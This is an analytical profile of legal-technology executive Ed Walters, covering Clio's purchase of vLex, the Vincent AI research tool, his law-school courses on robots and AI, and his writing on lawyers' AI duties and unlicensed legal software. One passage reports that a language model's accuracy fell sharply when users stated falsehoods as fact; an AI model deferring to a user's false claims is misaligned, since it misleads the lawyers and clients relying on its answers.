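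In the same interview Walters gave a good example of why it had not. A judicial opinion may come with concurrences and dissents, and in some Supreme Court cases a majority of the justices joins only certain parts. A tool that presents a dissent as the law is wrong even though its answer comes from a real document. He raised this as a weakness of general AI research tools, and said Fastcase and vLex had spent about four years and $5 million building Cert partly to deal with it. But any system that answers from retrieved opinions faces the same difficulty, since it has to sort them correctly as well as find them.

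Walters's current employer, Clio, now directly contradicts his 2023 claim. In *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* (2026), Clio tells lawyers that RAG does not eliminate hallucinations and that no current AI system can. It warns that the main risk with RAG is now that the tool will misdescribe or misapply a real authority.

### Clio buys vLex

Clio announced on June 30, 2025 that it would buy vLex for $1 billion. Clio's chief executive, Jack Newton, had first met Lluís Faus less than two months earlier. Spanish regulators approved the purchase in late October, and Clio announced on November 10 that it was complete, as Legal IT Insider's *Clio completes $1bn acquisition of vLex* (2025) reported. At the same time, Clio raised another $500 million at a $5 billion valuation and arranged to borrow up to $350 million. Oakley took a large part of its payment in Clio shares.

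Clio had practice management software but no law library. Newton wanted one partly as protection against OpenAI. "Data is really the only competitive moat that I believe is sustainable," he told LawSites (2025), which is close to what Walters had argued in March. The Vals research test gives this view modest support. ChatGPT, which could search the web, matched the legal products on accuracy but scored 70% for the quality of its sources, against their average of 76%. That difference matters to lawyers who have to cite sources in court, but it is a small advantage on which to base a billion-dollar purchase.

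The competitive advantage looks greater for material that is hard to find on the open web. Docket Alarm, which Fastcase had bought in 2018, held more than 860 million docket sheets and court filings by Walters's count. On the podcast he had Vincent profile an Illinois litigator, a friend from law school, and it summarized her major cases, her clients and her record on motions. He said this took about ten minutes. Nobody appears to have tested how accurate such profiles are.

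Clio, which had mostly served small and mid-sized firms, also wanted larger customers. It said that eight of the world's ten largest law firms already used vLex.

### The client's file as context

Clio says combining the companies makes sense because a legal AI tool needs information about the client's matter as well as the law. A lawyer can look up the deadline for suing over an injury in a legal library, but only the client's file shows when the injury happened. If the tool can't access the file, the lawyer has to enter the facts every time. Clio Work, which Clio introduced in October 2025, combines a firm's matter data with vLex's library and uses Vincent to do research and suggest strategy. In January 2026, Walters spoke to Artificial Lawyer about the integration and new tools for transactional work.

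The argument is sensible, but much of a file may be the client's side of the story, and models tend to accept what a user tells them. Clio itself cites a finding that the accuracy of GPT-4o, an older model, fell from 98% to 64% when a user presented a false statement as fact. A tool that reads the file may therefore build a well-cited argument on a fact the other side can disprove. None of the tests described above compared a tool's work with and without access to a firm's own files, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

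Clio has kept expanding. Nichols (2026), in *Clio’s AI legal workspace comes to Canada*, reported that Clio brought its AI workspace to Canada, its home market, in July 2026. It used case law acquired with another company, Jurisage, apparently because its existing library, which covered 110 jurisdictions, was not sufficient for Canada. Newton announced more products and another acquisition in October, according to Mach (2026), in *Lawyers often slow to adopt new tech because they ‘ask hard questions’*.

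### Walters's post at Clio

Clio named Walters vice president of legal innovation and strategy in December 2025, and its biography of him still listed that title in May 2026. Ambrogi reported that he would work on innovation across all of Clio's products, which does not obviously put him in charge of any one of them. Angel Faus took over the engineering work of integrating vLex's technology with Clio's, and Rosenthal continued to look after bar associations and law schools.

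Clio's biography of Walters credits him with nine patents, "forging a key partnership with OpenAI" and "building Vincent AI". But vLex launched Vincent five years before Walters arrived, so he can only have helped build the generative version that followed the merger.

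## Teaching and writing on robots, AI and the regulation of lawyers

Walters has taught law students since at least 2018 while working full time in legal publishing. On *Short Circuit 163* (2021), a podcast from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, he explained that his first course grew out of Bad Law Bot, Fastcase's automatic citator. The software did a job people had always done, and he wondered whether a company should answer for an algorithm's mistake in the same way as for an employee's. On a train to New York he ran into Tanina Rostain, a Georgetown law professor, and suggested he might someday teach a class on such questions. She called the next day to say the dean loved the idea and needed him in about seven weeks.

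### The courses

Walters did not say which year that was, but he was already discussing the course on a New York State Bar Association podcast in November 2018 (Walters, 2018, *The Law of Robots*). 2Civility's *Speaker Bio* lists the course's subjects as intelligent agents, autonomous machines, drones and robots. By early 2021 he was teaching at Georgetown each fall and at Cornell Law School and Cornell Tech, Cornell's New York City campus, each spring. He had also begun teaching a version only about self-driving cars.

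Georgetown Law's faculty page lists Walters as teaching The Law of Robots and a newer course, Gen AI & Big Law, which is a one-credit skills course. The school's *Course Offerings*, updated in July 2026, lists Law of Robots and The Law of Autonomous Vehicles as separate two-credit courses but doesn't name their teachers.

The last dated record of Walters at Cornell is the author's note to an article he published in May 2024. A 2025 D.C. Bar biography mentions only Georgetown and the University of Chicago, so he had probably stopped teaching at Cornell by then.

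Walters teaches Generative AI in Legal Practice at Chicago, which has offered the course each winter since 2024. According to UChicago Law, the course starts with the New York case in which lawyers cited opinions ChatGPT had invented. Students then use general and legal AI tools to review contracts, analyze complaints and do research, and compare the results in class. Walters warns them about an "illusion of completeness", in which an answer looks finished but leaves something out. One student, Vivian Hereens, had found in earlier courses that checking AI output could take longer than ordinary research. She finished the course more optimistic but still thought the tools were unreliable for some tasks.

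The students get special access to Vincent AI, which Walters's employer, Clio, sells. This gives Clio a chance to win over future customers, though the students also see how Vincent compares with its rivals.

### Who answers for a robot

Walters defines a robot as something that can sense, think and act in the real world. Unlike ordinary software, a robot can cause physical damage, such as by crashing a car. He does not think one legal category fits every robot, and on the podcast he described three levels. A simple robot is a tool like a crowbar, and the burglar who uses it is to blame. The maker of a machine built for cracking safes might be liable as an accomplice. A machine that nobody can fully predict or control might one day be liable itself. These levels closely match three models of criminal liability for AI that the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed in 2010.

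Walters illustrated the problem with a driverless car. Its owner sends it to pick up a grandmother, and on the way it drives through a school zone at 100 miles an hour. Suppose it also flattens a mailbox. It seems unfair to blame the owner, who was at home and could not have rewritten the software. The victim could sue the manufacturer for selling a defective product. But the car came with the proper warnings and was built as designed, so the only remaining claim is that the design was faulty.

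To win on that ground, the victim would have to show that a safer design was possible. Walters thought this almost impossible unless the harm was very great, because expert witnesses would cost far more than a mailbox and the manufacturer would know the system better than anyone. Holding the car liable would not help much either, since a car has no money. His remaining option was no-fault insurance, which would pay victims without deciding who was to blame.

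Walters may have dismissed the manufacturer's liability too soon. Many American courts let a jury infer a defect when a product fails in a way that products without defects ordinarily do not, even if nobody can identify the flaw. That rule could well apply to a car doing 100 in a school zone. His argument is stronger for a crash that a careful human driver might also have had.

He also looked for guidance in the thousands of American cases about horses that bolted or swerved. Scholars of accident law ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, and with a horse that may be the breeder or trainer. Walters compared companies such as Waymo and Tesla to horse trainers because they shape how the car behaves before anyone rides in it. The comparison is useful up to the sale. After that, a trainer has no control over the horse, but a car company can keep changing the software, and one bad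 update can affect every car it has sold.

Walters frames the course with a debate about whether new technology needs new legal rules. At a 1996 conference in Chicago, Judge Frank Easterbrook argued that there should be no "law of cyberspace", just as there should be no law of the horse. He said courts should apply general rules to new facts, because specialists who invent rules for a technology they barely understand will get them wrong. Lawrence Lessig replied that an old rule sometimes gives a perverse result on new facts and has to change.

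Walters sides mostly with Lessig. Police can often search a car without a warrant, partly because someone could drive it away before they get one. Walters asks whether they should also be able to search an empty car without a warrant when they could track it. On copyright, he asks who should own a baseball report that software generated from the box score, and suggests that perhaps nobody should.

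He was less clear about whether courts or legislatures should make the new rules. He likes how courts reason by analogy from older cases, and thinks legislators and agencies struggle to keep up with fast-changing technology. Yet when he later wrote about software that gives legal help, he asked legislatures to act.

### Must lawyers use AI?

In *The Model Rules of Autonomous Conduct*, Walters (2019) argued that the Model Rules, the American Bar Association's template for most states' legal ethics codes, permit lawyers to use AI and would increasingly require it. Some lawyers had feared that using AI would break the rules. Walters (2023) reprinted the article in *Now and Into the Future* for a Wisconsin bar conference, a few months after ChatGPT had made the question of lawyers' AI use urgent.

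His main argument rests on the duty of competence. Under the official comments, lawyers should use the methods of competent practitioners, keep up with relevant technology, and prepare more thoroughly when more is at stake. Walters turned this into a formula borrowed from negligence law, under which a lawyer has a duty to use a tool if *pd* > *m*. Here *p* is the probability that the tool makes a difference to the case, *d* is the monetary value of that difference, and *m* is the cost of the tool.

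Suppose a search tool costs $200 and has a 1% chance of finding a case worth $50,000 to the client. The expected benefit is $500, so the lawyer has a duty to use it. If the case is worth only $5,000, the expected benefit is $50 and the lawyer has no such duty.

Walters admitted that these quantities are hard to measure. A bigger problem is that the formula counts only a tool's potential benefits. If the same tool also has a 1% chance of causing the lawyer to make a $50,000 mistake, the expected benefit disappears, even before counting the time spent checking the tool's work. The argument is therefore strongest where someone has measured the tool's errors. Walters's best example was software that sorts documents for litigation, which studies had found could outperform human reviewers on large collections.

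He dealt with the other duties more briefly:

- **Confidentiality:** firms should keep control of client data and find out whether a tool learns from it.
- **Supervision:** a firm should take responsibility for software much as it does for a junior lawyer. Since lawyers cannot inspect the code, he suggested that malpractice insurers might set up a body to test and certify it.
- **Frivolous claims:** he asked whether a lawyer should press a client to settle if software puts the chance of winning at 26%.

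The last question is easier than he made it sound. A claim with a one-in-four chance of winning is not frivolous, and under the Model Rules the client decides whether to settle. The lawyer's job is to explain the odds and how reliable they are.

The article ends by warning that it may become unethical to rely on "conjecture (at best) or hunches (at worst)" where data can answer a question. Walters had made a similar case in *Data-Driven Law* (2019), a collection he edited, which argues that lawyers should support their experience with data instead of anecdotes. In one chapter, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack explain how to measure the accuracy of document-sorting software. Data can still mislead when the past cases differ from the client's, so a lawyer needs to judge which numbers apply.

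Fastcase sold some of the tools the article discusses, including Docket Alarm, and a professional duty to use them would have benefited the company. Walters limited the duty to tools that work and that the profession has widely adopted. The second condition is a weaker limit than it seems, because lawyers who buy a tool for fear of breaking the rules also help to make it widely adopted.

Walters maintains that the existing rules cover generative AI without modification. Swisher makes a deeper objection in *The Right to (Human) Counsel*, arguing that the rules assume humans will practice law, whereas AI will do most of the work in future. In a 2024 ethics opinion, the American Bar Association largely agreed with Walters about current tools, applying lawyers' existing duties to generative AI without requiring lawyers to use it. Swisher's objection becomes much stronger if lawyers approve work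 they no longer have the time or knowledge to check, because a duty to supervise then protects nobody.

### Legal help from unlicensed software

Every state prohibits the unauthorized practice of law (UPL), or providing legal services without a licence, and about two-thirds make it a misdemeanor. In *Re-Regulating UPL in an Age of AI*, Walters (2024) considers how the prohibition should apply to software that people use without a lawyer.

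He begins with New Yorkers sued by debt collectors for money they do not owe. An estimated 70–90% never respond, so they lose automatically. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to help them fill in the state's one-page answer form, but doing so risked breaking the law against the unauthorized practice of law (UPL).

One difficulty is that nobody has managed to define the practice of law. The American Bar Association drafted a definition in 2002 and gave up a year later. In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a CD-ROM of fill-in legal forms, broke the state's UPL law, and the legislature then changed the law to allow such software. Walters also cites a 1981 study by Deborah Rhode, which found that only 11% of UPL cases against unlicensed people included a specific claim of harm to a client. He argues that the rules even discourage improvement, because the better a program's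 help is, the more it looks like legal practice.

Walters wants legislatures to regulate the harm instead. Companies would have to carry insurance against mistakes, as some states require of companies testing self-driving cars, and tell users whether the company has a law licence. Users who received negligent advice could sue. He thinks this would compensate the people companies hurt, give companies a reason to improve, and leave honest providers alone. Insurers would add some discipline by charging careless companies more.

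He argues that the need is urgent because most people get no help now with their legal problems. In a survey by the sociologist Rebecca Sandefur, 66% of adults had faced at least one civil legal problem in the previous 18 months, and people got help with only 22% of those problems. That figure does not show how many of the other problems software could reach. Sandefur also found that people often do not think of their problems as legal, and those people are unlikely to look for a legal chatbot, however cheap.

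Walters concedes that some users will never notice a mistake and others will be unable to pay for a lawsuit. The problem is worse than he allows, because the New York debts in his opening example are often too small to justify hiring a lawyer, and a lawsuit over bad advice about one of them would usually be too small as well. Insurance does not solve this, because an insurer pays only when someone makes a claim. Walters answers that lawsuits are still more precise than a ban that punishes good and bad software alike. That is a fair point against the ban, but his plan would need a public agency that can act for many users at once.

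Walters recommended using the law against deceptive advertising as an alternative to rules on the unauthorized practice of law. The Federal Trade Commission later relied on that law in a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. The Commission's order, finalized in early 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence.

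His constitutional arguments have not done as well. A trial judge had protected Upsolve under the First Amendment, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court threw out that order and told the judge to apply a test more favorable to the state. The case was mainly about free advice from trained volunteers, so even a win for Upsolve might not protect a commercial chatbot. Walters also suggested that the Sixth Amendment right to choose one's lawyer would probably extend to software. That right applies only in criminal cases, and the Supreme Court said in the decision he cites that it does not cover advocates who are not members of the bar.

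State bodies have taken different approaches since the article was published. A New York Senate bill introduced in 2025 would let people sue a company whose chatbot gives advice reserved for licensed professionals, even if the company had warned them that the chatbot was not human. Like Walters, the bill's sponsors rely on private lawsuits, but they would use them to enforce the licensing rules he wants to relax. Thomson Reuters complains that state bars are considering rules for AI legal help before any harm has occurred.

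In *Modernizing unauthorized practice of law regulations to embrace technology*, the National Center for State Courts urges courts and bars to make room for responsible AI tools. It looks for reforms within the existing rules on the unauthorized practice of law (UPL), a more modest approach than Walters's. Markovich (2026), in *From UPL to consumer protection, a framework for tech-enabled legal services*, is closer to Walters's position, arguing that UPL law suits people who represent others in court but fits software poorly. No state appears to have adopted Walters's combination of disclosure, compulsory insurance and private lawsuits.

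Walters was vLex's chief strategy officer when he wrote the article. In his author's note, he says that the views are not his employer's but does not name the employer, though in the text he lists vLex among the world's most advanced legal technology companies. His proposals would not have directly affected vLex's main business, because he excluded tools sold to lawyers, such as Vincent. Good consumer software could even take work from the law firms that buy from Clio. But Walters thinks compulsory insurance has the advantage that only large, established companies could afford it. That would suit a company like vLex and could shut out a small nonprofit like Upsolve.

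### Public service

Walters serves on the Leaders Council of the Legal Services Corporation, the nonprofit through which Congress funds civil legal aid, and on the board of Gifts for the Homeless. In 2023 he was also a director of Pro Bono Net, which uses technology to widen access to legal help, and of Public.Resource.Org, which won a Supreme Court case against Georgia. His Georgetown biography no longer lists either post.
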